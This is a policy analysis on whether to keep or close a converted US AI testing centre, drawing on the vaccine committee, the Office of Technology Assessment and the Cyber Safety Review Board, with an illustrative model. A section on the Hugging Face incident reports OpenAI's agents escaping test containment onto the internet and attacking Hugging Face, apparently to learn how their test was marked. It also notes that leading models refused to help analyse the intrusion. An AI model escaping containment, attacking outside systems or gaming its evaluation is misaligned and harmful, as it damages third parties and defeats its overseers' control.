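Doctors can switch to another vaccine schedule, but their patients' insurers don't have to follow it. In August 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. Ron Kroening, a 63-year-old with asthma, got it on his doctor's advice and paid $40. His insurer said it did not cover the vaccine because the committee had not recommended it, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*. If he had been on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, he would have paid nothing, because Congress wrote coverage of flu vaccines into the Medicare statute.

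A one-month delay by the committee can postpone insurance coverage of a vaccine by a year. Plans that follow the calendar year may have to cover a vaccine from January 2028 if the committee recommends it in December 2026, but not until January 2029 if the recommendation comes in January 2027. The later date looks more likely for the Moderna vaccine, since nominations for new members stay open until December 31. COVID-19 vaccines are an exception, because Congress requires coverage within 15 days of a recommendation.

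| Group | How the committee still affects them | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Children eligible for Vaccines for Children | The committee must vote to add a vaccine to the programme | They can still get vaccines already on the list |
| Adults under 65 with private insurance | Plans need not pay for a new vaccine without a recommendation | Insurers have pledged to cover vaccines the committee already recommends |
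| Pharmacy customers in some states | Pharmacists may not give a new vaccine without a recommendation | Older recommendations still count |
| People on Medicare who want a flu vaccine | Hardly at all | Congress guaranteed the coverage by statute |

The committee affected these people whether or not they trusted it. Kroening, who used to work on immunisation programmes, followed his own doctor's advice and was still billed.

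### How legal authority raised the cost of conversion

The medical societies published their own schedules, but they cannot add a vaccine to Vaccines for Children or require an insurer to pay for one. If the committee had been purely advisory, those schedules might have ended most of the damage. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' work a necessary "Band-Aid" because they lack the resources to replace a functioning committee.

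The new members also came close to using their authority over Vaccines for Children. The committee's vice-chair had said it would vote on changes to the program at its February 2026 meeting. The health department postponed that meeting to March 18, and Murphy suspended the appointments on March 16. Without the ruling, a committee that the main medical societies no longer trusted might have cut the vaccines available to millions of children from poorer families.

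Defenders of a converted body can reply that the same legal authority allowed the medical groups to challenge the changes in court. Murphy blocked O'Neill's schedule largely because Congress had named the committee in so many statutes. Without that legal role, the case against O'Neill would have been much weaker. But the ruling came nine months after the dismissals, and Murphy found that doctors had meanwhile spent unpaid time discussing vaccines that used to be routine. His remedy also stopped the committee from doing useful work.

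Since March 2026, the committee has kept its name, its charter and its place in the law but has had too few members to vote. The medical groups had asked the court to stop its meetings, which suggests that they preferred an idle committee to one whose mission had been changed, at least for a while. This is the case's strongest support for abolishing such a body. But the groups did not want the committee to disappear. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the plaintiffs, is encouraging qualified experts to apply for membership.

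Leaving the committee idle also does more harm as time passes. Existing recommendations remain in force, but new vaccines and evidence keep arriving. Rochelle Walensky, a professor at Harvard Medical School, listed some of the unanswered questions, such as whether to recommend an extra early measles dose during the current outbreak. The court's order even suspended a recommendation on new products against RSV, though insurers seem to be covering them anyway. Closing the committee would have similar effects unless Congress changed the laws that depend on it.

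Congress guaranteed Medicare coverage of flu vaccines directly, so older patients kept their coverage when the committee stopped working. A law that makes people depend on an AI institute should likewise specify what happens when the institute can't act. The Great American AI Act, for example, could let states resume enforcing their own rules on AI development if the US centre stopped supervising the auditors it licensed.

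### Whether outsiders could check an AI institute as easily

The vaccine case gives some reason to hope that a body whose mission has changed will not falsely reassure people. Doctors did not go on trusting the committee just because it had kept its name. Respected outsiders examined the same evidence, reached different conclusions and said so publicly. But they could do this quickly only because much of the evidence on vaccines is public. With enough time and expertise, the Vaccine Integrity Project could review published studies without a manufacturer's permission.

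Outsiders can check far less when a company has not yet released an AI model. If the US centre told ministers in an allied country that such a model was safe, a university could not repeat the centre's test until the company gave it access or released the model. Even then, the university would probably not get the versions with safeguards removed that government testers have sometimes used, or the classified information needed for some weapons tests.

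The British institute is the nearest equivalent to the paediatricians' academy, because it has the staff and often the access to reach its own conclusions about American models. But that access is voluntary, and the White House reportedly interrupted it in September 2026. By contrast, no official could have stopped the paediatricians from reading published vaccine trials.

Some signs of conversion are visible without access to models. The paediatricians published their own schedule before the committee had a long record of bad recommendations. People who follow the US AI centre can also point to its vacant directorship and missing reports as good reasons to trust it less. But while the paediatricians could tell parents which vaccines to get, the centre's critics usually can't tell anyone whether a particular unreleased model is dangerous.

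Converting the US centre therefore does less direct harm than converting the vaccine committee, because no one's medical care or legal rights depend on the centre's findings. But people who trust the centre would find its mistakes harder to discover than the committee's. Giving the centre more authority would increase the possible harm without making its work easier to check. A bill that strengthens it should also give independent researchers access to unreleased models, under confidentiality rules where necessary, and let them publish disagreements with the centre's findings.

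## Two bodies closed: the Office of Technology Assessment and the Cyber Safety Review Board

The vaccine committee kept its place in the law even after it stopped working. People who would rather close a converted body expect the public to notice that it is gone and demand something better. Two American closures test that expectation. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated serious hacking incidents.

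Neither body's mission had been changed before it closed, and the politicians and officials who closed them talked about saving money, not about replacing them with better ones. The cases are therefore good evidence of what can follow a closure, but weaker evidence of what campaigners could achieve by planning one.

### What the office did for Congress

Congress created the office in 1972 because many members thought the executive branch knew far more about technology than they did. Representative Chuck Mosher complained in the debate that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set the office's policies and chose its director. Committee chairs could request studies, in which the staff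 worked with outside experts to set out the options and the drawbacks of each without recommending one.

The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* describes the Office of Technology Assessment's work on lie detectors. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use the machines more widely to find out who was leaking classified information. The office concluded that they could detect stress but could not reliably tell whether lying or some other anxiety had caused it. Congress put the expansion on hold, and a few years later it used the same work when considering limits on lie-detector tests by private employers. The people who requested the office's studies could act on them, an advantage the US AI centre has never had.

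The office was small. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, and from the mid-1980s Congress capped the office's own employees at 143. Some accounts put the staff at around 200, probably because they include contractors. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and shorter documents in total.

### The arguments of 1995

Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995 after pledging to cut congressional staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions on every subject, could probably take over many of the Office of Technology Assessment's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of Congress's own budget, told the House that several agencies were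 doing much the same work, including the research service and the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. He also admitted that the Office of Technology Assessment had "done a good job".

Critics had two older complaints, that the office was slow and that it was biased. A full study usually took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, later said that too many reports came out well after Congress had made its decision. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the staff of trying to discredit Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, although the same paper praised the office's quality controls. Three outside reviewers told the office's director not to withdraw the disputed study. Heritage replied that the reviewers were also unsympathetic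 to missile defence.

Supporters said no other agency could do the job. Senator Daniel Inouye pointed out that GAO employed auditors and accountants, that the research service was busy with members' requests, and that both faced budget cuts. The New Republic reports that in a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half the respondents called the office "very" useful and none called it "not useful." A 1993 study by two think tanks, one conservative and one more liberal, found that members of both parties considered it highly credible.

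Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed a compromise that would have cut 50 of 190 jobs, reduced the budget from $22 million to $15 million and moved the remaining analysts into the research service. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would substantially harm the research service, and the final law left the merger out. Congress gave the office $3.6 million to close down, and the money ran out in February 1996.

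The critics' best argument was that the office was slow, which justified demanding shorter studies but not closing it. They also argued that it duplicated other agencies' work, in effect predicting that those agencies could replace it, and that prediction turned out badly. If GAO had already been doing the same work, Congress would not have needed to pay it for a trial project in 2001 to find out whether it could do so.

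### Three decades of attempts at revival

Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still legally has its duties, its powers and the right to request information from any federal agency. For years hardly anyone tried to use this authority, and the Congressional Research Service found no bill to restore the office between 1997 and 2000. The table lists the main attempts to fund it since then.

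| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $20 million a year for six years | Died in committee, with 87 cosponsors |
| 2003 | $20 million a year for six years | Died in committee, with 65 cosponsors |
| 2007 | $25 million a year for six years, as part of an energy bill | Died in committee |
| 2011 and 2014 | $2.5 million | House rejected both amendments |
| 2016 | $2.5 million | House rejected it, 179–223 |
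| 2017 | $2.5 million | House rejected it |
| 2018 | An amendment to reopen the office | House rejected it |
| 2019 | $6 million | House approved it, but the final law left it out |

These votes measure support only roughly. House spending rules led sponsors to look for savings elsewhere, usually in accounts for maintaining the Capitol and other congressional buildings, so some members may have voted to protect the repairs. Still, supporters asked for less over time. Even the $6 million requested in 2019 was less than a fifth of the 1995 budget, adjusted for inflation.

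Party control explains only part of this. The one success in the House came after Democrats had won it back, and a Republican Senate then had to agree to the final law. But Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency in 2009 and 2010, and the research service lists no bill or amendment to revive the office in those years. They controlled all three again in 2021 and 2022, when another bill to restore the office failed to advance. This should worry anyone who supports closing an AI institute in the expectation that a friendlier government will replace it, because a party can be sympathetic to an idea for years without finding the time or money for it.

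In October 2026, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the latest bill. One of his cosponsors is Jay Obernolte, who also wrote the bills to put the US AI centre into law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that the bill would rename the body the Congressional Office of Technology. Much of the bill responds to the complaints of 1995. To address the complaint about slowness, it would require the office to answer requests for technical help within 14 days. To address the complaint about bias, the office's board would try to balance the full studies it approved between the two parties' requests, and would publish the director's yearly report on the numbers. The office would also coordinate with GAO and the research service to avoid duplicating their work.

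The office has lacked funding since 1996. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* reports that the bill names no sum of money and that Takano introduced it with about two months left in the congressional calendar.

### What the surviving statute contributed

People who want to keep an emptied agency often argue that its statute is the hardest part to replace. The Office of Technology Assessment is a good test of this argument because its statute was nearly all that remained of it. The Congressional Research Service thinks Congress could probably reopen the office just by funding it, though the 1995 law's references to "abolition" might make it wise to state that intention clearly. Members have therefore been able to propose reviving the office through an amendment to an annual spending bill, without having to design a new agency and argue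 over its powers.

This route has a precedent. In 1995 Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures, and in 2009 it reopened the conference with $1.5 million.

But reviving the office would still take time, even with the statute in place. Congress would have to appoint a new board, the board would have to choose a director, and the director would have to hire analysts and find them somewhere to work. The consumer bureau was in a much stronger position in 2021 because it still had its money and most of its staff. Reviving the office under the old law would also bring back its old design and the objections to it, and Takano has wanted to amend the law since at least 2019. The statute made revival easier to propose, but there is little sign that it made members more willing to fund it.

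The office's reports may have been more useful than its statute. In November 2001, after someone had mailed anthrax to news organisations and a Senate office, lawmakers at a hearing cited the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 study of weapons of mass destruction. They could still use the study, but they had nobody to ask about what had changed in the eight years since. An AI institute's test results would probably go out of date much faster.

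### The substitute at GAO

To replace the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress first turned to the National Academies, private non-profit bodies that advise the government on science, but its use of them soon returned to the earlier level. In 2001 it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. GAO published the resulting study of biometric technology for border security in November 2002, nearly seven years after the old office's money ran out.

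Progress after that was slow. In 2004 the House rejected an amendment to give GAO $30 million for an assessment centre. GAO published 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020, but none between April 2005 and July 2010. The work expanded substantially only from 2019, when GAO set up a science and technology team of 49 people and planned to expand it to as many as 140. That would be close to the old office's 143 employees, although GAO's team also audits federal science programmes and writes engineering guides.

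Some critics doubt that an audit agency can do this work as well as a dedicated office. A Washington Post editorial argued in 2018 that GAO's culture centres on audits and investigations, and that it has too few permanent experts whom members of Congress can get to know. The American Action Forum, a think tank, complained that GAO's reports contain few policy options, but thought that Congress could fix this with clearer instructions and more money.

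GAO's assessment team probably weakened the case for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2007 the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended a small permanent team at GAO, and said it had decided against a separate body because money was short. Congress gave GAO $2.5 million for the work, and there was no bill to restore the old office in the next two years, even though Democrats controlled Congress. That could be a coincidence, since the country was also in a financial crisis.

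The evidence from 2019 is more direct. The National Academy of Public Administration carried out a study, ordered by Congress, of whether Congress needed a separate source of scientific advice, but did not evaluate reopening the office. Its panel said that Congress had made its preference clear by building up GAO. One panel member, Michael McCord, told a hearing that reviving the office would not be a terrible idea, but that Congress had chosen not to for 25 years. He questioned whether a revived office would have enough support to last.

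The campaign to revive the office seems, in turn, to have helped GAO grow. When Congress ordered that study in 2018, it acknowledged the recent requests to restore the office's funding, and in the same instructions it encouraged GAO to create a more prominent technology office. A campaigner who cared more about the function than the institution could count this as a partial success, but it took more than twenty years. GAO's growth also made the old office harder to argue for, because opponents can now say that GAO already does the work. R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* mentions GAO as a possible place to recreate the function, and finds that conservatives in particular still doubt that the old model would suit Congress today.

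Congress has not completely filled the gap. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes congressional staff who come to think tanks because their boss wants to do something about AI and has given them no other direction. Outside groups train some of them through fellowships, and AI companies give briefings that match their own interests. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, the same amount the House once voted to spend on reopening the office.

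### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden's 2021 executive order on cybersecurity required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which it did the following year. The board's members were government officials and private experts who investigated what had gone wrong in major incidents and published recommendations. Its role was much like that of air-crash investigators, but it had no statute of its own.

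Gizmodo lists the board's three completed reviews, which covered the Log4Shell flaw in widely used software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and the 2023 theft of emails from accounts hosted by Microsoft. The last, published in 2024, was the most critical of a single company. The board concluded that Microsoft, one of the government's main software suppliers, could have prevented the intrusion and had an inadequate security culture. A company is unlikely to include such a judgement in its own account of an incident.

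On January 20, 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees. *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (Nextgov, 2025) reports that his memo gave two reasons, "eliminating the misuse of resources" and making sure that the department's activities put national security first. Three unnamed people told Defense One that the dismissals were part of a drive to cut costs (*DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’*, 2025). The memo did not name the Cyber Safety Review Board, so Huffman gave no specific reason for dismissing its members.

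The second reason fits the board badly, because its members were working on an inquiry closely tied to national security. They were investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to China that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The inquiry had begun only in late 2024, and Nextgov expected the dismissals to delay it.

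Huffman invited the former members to reapply, so the closure may not have been meant to be permanent. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a post by someone who had served on or worked with two of the department's other committees, predicted that the new committees would tell the department what it wanted to hear. On that view, the dismissals were the first step of a conversion, like Kennedy's dismissal of the vaccine committee five months later. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that the board's future was in question, and it remains unclear whether the department has appointed a new board.

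### Who investigated the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any person telling them to. This was the kind of incident the board might have examined. The most detailed public accounts came from the company responsible, researchers it invited in, and an industry group.

OpenAI published its own report on August 26 and admitted that it could have reacted sooner (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). By late May, one of its teams had noticed that models under test were getting onto the open internet. The admission was damaging, so the report was more than public relations, but OpenAI had chosen what to investigate and what to publish.

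The most independent account with inside access appeared on the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the three researchers back twice after they raised questions about the data. It gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

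METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except the general terms of the arrangement. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is better than most outside reviewers get from an AI company. There were far too many records for three people to read, so the team had to rely on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read most of them.

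The limits on what the researchers could investigate were more serious than the redactions. OpenAI restricted them to events from June 26 to July 13, a period that began a month after its staff had noticed the earlier escapes. It also excluded its own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. The researchers could therefore explain how the agents had behaved, but could not assess whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in May or whether its remedies were adequate, which are the kinds of questions the board had asked about Microsoft.

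Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their unflattering conclusions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. Even so, an investigator who needs an invitation has a reason to be tactful that an official body with a guaranteed role would not have.

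A third review came from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit whose members work in corporate security. The review drew on information from Hugging Face and several hundred of those members, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). According to that July account, the models broke in to steal the answers to their test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' own records, concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test was marked. Access to those records therefore changed the explanation of the attack, and a public board without it might have repeated the mistake.

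The board might not have done better. Someone in the administration would first have had to ask it to investigate. Unless Congress had given it the power to demand evidence, OpenAI would still have decided how much to show it. Its members from industry might also have included OpenAI's customers or competitors. But OpenAI could not have ruled out questions about its own conduct or edited the findings, and later readers could have compared the board's judgement with those in the earlier reviews.

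METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. An executive order alone could not guarantee that access.

### Staff, replacement and public notice

The office lost its people for good. Houghton's plan would have kept about 140 of them together, but without it they no longer shared an employer, and GAO had to develop its own methods years later. Most of the board's members had other jobs to return to. Chris Krebs, for example, who had resigned two days before the dismissals, was an executive at the security company SentinelOne. A willing secretary could therefore reassemble much of the board's expertise in weeks, but the work on Salt Typhoon would be harder to recover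 the longer the delay.

If the US AI centre closed, it would probably end up like the Office of Technology Assessment. The centre's testers work there full time, and AI companies would immediately hire many of them. Those who joined a company could no longer test its models as outsiders, and hiring them back would be expensive.

A substitute appeared in both cases, but neither fully replaced the body that had closed. GAO's was public and lasting but arrived late. The review of the Hugging Face attack took only weeks, but it depended on a company's permission and covered a single incident. If the AI centre closed, the most likely immediate replacement would also be reviews that depend on a company's permission, since METR and similar groups already test models for companies. These groups could do much of the technical work, but they could not require the next company to let them in and would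 have little access to classified information.

The abolitionist's expectation fares worst on public notice. People who followed Congress closely noticed that the office had gone, and some have campaigned for its return ever since, but they never persuaded both chambers to fund it. The board's dismissal made the news for a few days, and a week later its former members were still mostly silent, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. The attack on Hugging Face eighteen months later was an obvious occasion to complain that the country no longer had an official investigator, but that complaint is hard to find in the coverage. Much of the argument in the following weeks was about whether to restrict open-weight models, because Hugging Face had used a Chinese one to analyse the intrusion after leading American models refused to help.

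Congress may still ask the questions that OpenAI ruled out. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats who expect to chair committees from January 2027 have promised to investigate AI companies. Committees can issue subpoenas, which METR cannot. But each chair will choose what to investigate, and several are already defending their committees' jurisdiction against a proposed panel on AI. None of them has to produce a technical report that the next investigator can build on.

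## How often closed bodies return, and a worked comparison of keeping and closing

Congress has not funded the Office of Technology Assessment for thirty years, but it reopened the Administrative Conference after fourteen. People deciding whether to defend a converted AI institute would like to know which outcome is more common. Political scientists have counted closures of government bodies since the 1970s, and their figures give a rough idea of whether a converted body will last until a friendlier government arrives. The figures help much less in judging whether that government could restore the body's original work.

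### How long government bodies last

Scholars long assumed that government agencies almost never die. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested this on more than 400 units of the US executive departments and found that most had survived. According to Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, 15% of the federal agencies Kaufman found in 1923 had gone by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reports Kaufman's result as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, or about 6%. The two figures are probably compatible, because 27 is 15% of 180 and the other agencies may have been created after 1923.

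Either way, Kaufman's closure rate is too low, because he compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and missed any that opened and closed in between. He also admitted that his selection favoured continuity. Lewis used the US Government Manual, an official directory that lists closed agencies in an appendix. He found 426 agencies started since 1946, of which 251 had closed by the end of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

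Lewis also found that agencies founded by statute were about half as likely to close as those the executive had set up alone. The yearly risk of closure was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president who had overseen the agency's creation. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the data without the temporary agencies. Of the 398 agencies left, 227 had closed, and the median lifetime was 12 years. The risk of closure started low, peaked when an agency was about five years old and then declined. They argue that this is because politicians learn about an agency mainly from its occasional failures, and wait to see several before closing it because closure is hard to undo. The pattern fits this explanation, but they could not rule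 out that agencies simply become more expensive to run in their first few years. They also found fewer closures in years with large deficits, perhaps because closing an agency costs money at first.

The party that founded a body may close it, as a hostile successor might. Boin and colleagues studied 63 bodies that date from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which only 16 still existed in 2007. Of the others, 83% closed while Roosevelt's own party, the Democrats, controlled both Congress and the presidency. The eight bodies created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with about 31 years for the rest. Eight is a small sample, and some of these bodies may have been meant only for the Depression.

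The British evidence is less consistent. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 public bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. They counted 420 closures, with a median age of 10 years, and found that a change in the government's political position made no measurable difference to closures. But James, Petrovsky and colleagues, in *The Politics of Agency Death*, found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. They studied executive agencies, which deliver services and have less independence. Greasley and Hanretty had excluded these agencies.

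Greasley and Hanretty suggest one reason why a change of government might not matter. Arm's-length bodies may adapt to a new government's wishes just enough to protect themselves, and a minister who can redirect a body has little to gain from closing it. If so, some bodies survive because they have been converted, and a high survival rate should not reassure anyone who cares about their original work.

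However, when Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organisations of all kinds die, the American federal government had the highest average rate, above the private sector. The US AI centre has several of the risk factors: it has no founding statute, it was set up under a president from a different party, and it will be five years old in November 2028. Divided government from January 2027 should lower the risk a little, although the Commerce secretary could close the centre without a vote in Congress. These comparisons are loose, because Lewis excluded research institutions, advisory bodies and offices too small for the manual, and the centre resembles all three in some ways.

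### Why survival is a poor guide to revival

Most of the rules researchers use to count agency closures treat a body whose mission has been changed as surviving. Lewis counts an agency as closed if it disappears along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change. The US centre has had new names and new tasks but has stayed inside NIST, so by his rule it has survived. Boin and colleagues would also count it as surviving, because they do not treat a new name and some new functions as an ending.

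Greasley and Hanretty define closure more broadly. They are interested in any event that might lead people to reconsider their beliefs about a body, and they argue that renaming one wipes out the reputation it has built up. On that view, the AI Safety Institute may have closed in June 2025. Neither answer settles whether its staff still do the work that people wanted from it. Dommett and Skelcher (2014) point out in *Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform* that an agency's presence from one year to the next shows only that nobody terminated it.

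A count of surviving bodies doesn't show which functions they lost. In 2010 Britain's new government reportedly considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency, but kept it and moved its work on labelling and authenticity to ministers' own departments. That work was the most relevant to the next crisis, when horse meat was found in ready meals labelled as containing beef. Greasley and Hanretty report that the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to the 2010 changes.

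Bodies that have lost most of their money are also hard to classify. Carpenter and Lewis mentioned the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board as possible examples of agencies that budget cuts had made ineffectual, but they did not analyse such cases separately. They thought that these cases were rare and that the cuts often came shortly before formal closure, though they gave no count to support the second point. If that point is right, a body that has lost most of its money is a risky place to keep anything for a later government.

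Counts of terminated agencies can also mislead in the other direction. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they closed the National Biological Service and the Bureau of Mines. Most of the Biological Service's staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. More than 1,200 Bureau of Mines employees lost their jobs, and the government dropped most of the bureau's functions. Lewis counts both as terminations, but a later government would have found it far easier to restore the Biological Service's work than the Bureau of Mines's.

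Greasley and Hanretty come closest to recording revivals. If a British body vanished from the official lists for two years and later returned under the same or a similar name, they coded it as a refounding. They don't say how many refoundings they found, but excluding them barely changes the results, so there may have been few. Their method would miss work that resumed under a different name. Carpenter and Lewis call it "virtually impossible to recreate" a closed agency, but they assume this in their model and did not test it.

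To estimate how often revival works, someone would need to list converted and closed bodies and find out, for each one, whether a later government wanted the original work back, whether it succeeded and how long it took. None of these studies does this. The comparison below therefore uses illustrative numbers to find out which of them matter most.

### A simple model

Suppose a government that wants the original work restored will be in office for H months. It succeeds with probability p, and needs d months to do so. Scrutiny here means testing whose results reach people outside the administration who can question the officials responsible. The expected months of scrutiny are then

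p × (H − d)

Let H be 48 months, the length of a presidential term, and let p be 0.5 whether or not the old body still exists. For a new body, d is 12.5 months, roughly the time between the announcement of the AI Safety Institute and its first published evaluation. For a kept body, d is a guess of 4 months, which allows time to appoint a director, lift the restrictions on publishing and release a first report. This guess is reasonable for a body that still has its staff, since the US centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after the model came out.

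- Keeping the body yields 0.5 × (48 − 4) = 22 months.
- Closing it and starting again yields 0.5 × (48 − 12.5) = 17.75 months.

Keeping therefore gains 4.25 months, or about 9% of the term. When p is the same for both options, H cancels out and the gain is p × (12.5 − 4), so a longer term in office would not increase it. Even if revival were certain, the gain would be only 8.5 months.

The figure of 12.5 months may make closing look better than it is. It starts when the Biden administration announced the institute, but a new government would first have to decide that it wanted one. If that took six months, closing would yield 14.75 months and the gain from keeping would rise to 7.25 months. But a second institute could be set up faster than the first, because NIST has published methods to build on and the companies are used to government testers. If a new body needed only eight months, keeping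 would gain only two months.

The model also assumes that the kept body lasts until the willing government takes office. The median lifetime of 12 years in the survival research implies a closure risk of about 6% a year, or 11% over two years, if the risk is constant. The US centre's risk is probably higher, for the reasons given above. If the chance that someone closes it anyway is 20%, the expected gain falls by a fifth, to 3.4 months.

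### The cost of waiting

The kept body may do harm before anyone revives it. Suppose the conversion lasts another 24 months, about the time from the end of 2026 to the next presidential inauguration. Each month, the body may give some false assurance but also do some useful work. The monthly net harm is the harm from the false assurance minus the value of the work, both measured in months of scrutiny. If it exceeds 4.25 ÷ 24, or about 0.18, the harm from waiting outweighs the gain from keeping the body.

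That is a low threshold. Someone who thinks that a month of false assurance does as much harm as a week of scrutiny does good, and that the centre's present work is worthless, should want to close it. But if they value the work at 0.1, the net harm falls to about 0.15 and keeping the centre is better by 0.65 of a month. Nobody can measure the harm of false assurance or the value of the work that precisely.

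The American evidence suggests that the net harm is small. No legislator or regulator is known to have dropped a demand because the US centre exists, and its staff were still testing models last summer. If the work does more good than the false assurance does harm, waiting strengthens the case for keeping the body. A net benefit of 0.1 a month would raise the gain from 4.25 months to 6.65.

The threshold also rises as the wait gets shorter, because closing a body can prevent only future harm. The net harm would have to exceed 0.35 a month to justify closing with 12 months left, and 0.71 a month with six months left. The case for abolition is therefore strongest early in a hostile government's term, and campaigners who have put up with a converted body for three years have little reason to give up on it in the fourth.

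### Changing the chance of revival

The comparison so far assumes that closing the body does not change the chance, p, that a willing government restores scrutiny. Abolitionists expect closing to raise it. Leaving aside any loss from waiting, the two options are equal if closing raises p from 50% to 62% (22 ÷ 35.5).

The long failure to revive the Office of Technology Assessment gives little reason to expect even a 12-percentage-point increase. Closing could also lower the chance, because a government with many priorities might give new orders to an existing team but never build a new one. If p for a new body were 0.4, keeping would be ahead by 7.8 months.

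The result also depends heavily on staff. A kept body that has lost its experts has to hire and train people much as a new one would. If it needs ten months instead of four, keeping yields 19 months and the gain shrinks to 1.25, which a net loss from waiting of only about 0.05 a month would cancel. The consumer bureau took two to three years to rebuild its workforce, so even ten months could be optimistic for a body that has lost most of its people.

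| Change to the starting assumptions | Keeping (months) | Closing (months) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 17.75 | Keeping, by 4.25 |
| New government takes six months to decide on a new body | 22 | 14.75 | Keeping, by 7.25 |
| Kept body has lost its staff | 19 | 17.75 | Keeping, by 1.25 |
| Waiting has a net cost of 0.25 a month for 24 months | 16 | 17.75 | Closing, by 1.75 |
| Closing raises the chance of success to 62% | 22 | 22 | Equal |
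| Closing lowers the chance of success to 40% | 22 | 14.2 | Keeping, by 7.8 |
| Staff have left, and closing raises the chance to 55% | 19 | 19.5 | Closing, by 0.5 |

The last row should worry defenders of a converted body most. It assumes only that the office has lost its staff and that its replacement has a slightly better chance, without any dramatic assumption about false assurance or public outrage. Defenders should therefore care at least as much about keeping the body's staff as about keeping its name in the budget.

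### What the model leaves out

The model weights every month equally, but scrutiny is worth far more during a crisis. If the centre closed now and a new one took 12.5 months to start in 2029, the gap would last about three years. If the risk of a serious incident is 2% a month (also an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one during that gap is about 52%. If the centre stayed open, its team could at least advise the government on what had happened, though officials might not ask. A crisis with no testing body might increase demand for a new one, although the attack on Hugging Face does not seem to have revived the Cyber Safety Review Board.

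The basic formula leaves out secret testing, even when a company fixes a flaw that government testers reported privately, because nobody outside the administration can question the result. In principle, the cost of waiting includes the value of this work, but outsiders can hardly estimate that value while the findings stay secret. Abolitionists who set it at zero assume that the testers have found nothing useful or that another agency would find the same flaws. A single fix to a widely used product could be worth more than the 4.25-month gain.

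A better-designed successor would strengthen the case for closing. In the model, a month of scrutiny from a new body is worth the same as a month from the old one. If the new body had legal access to models and a duty to publish, each month might be worth more. Each would have to be worth about 24% more to make up the difference between 17.75 and 22 months, which is plausible for a body that companies could not refuse. A founding statute would also help the new body outlast the government that created it, but the model does not count anything after that government leaves office.

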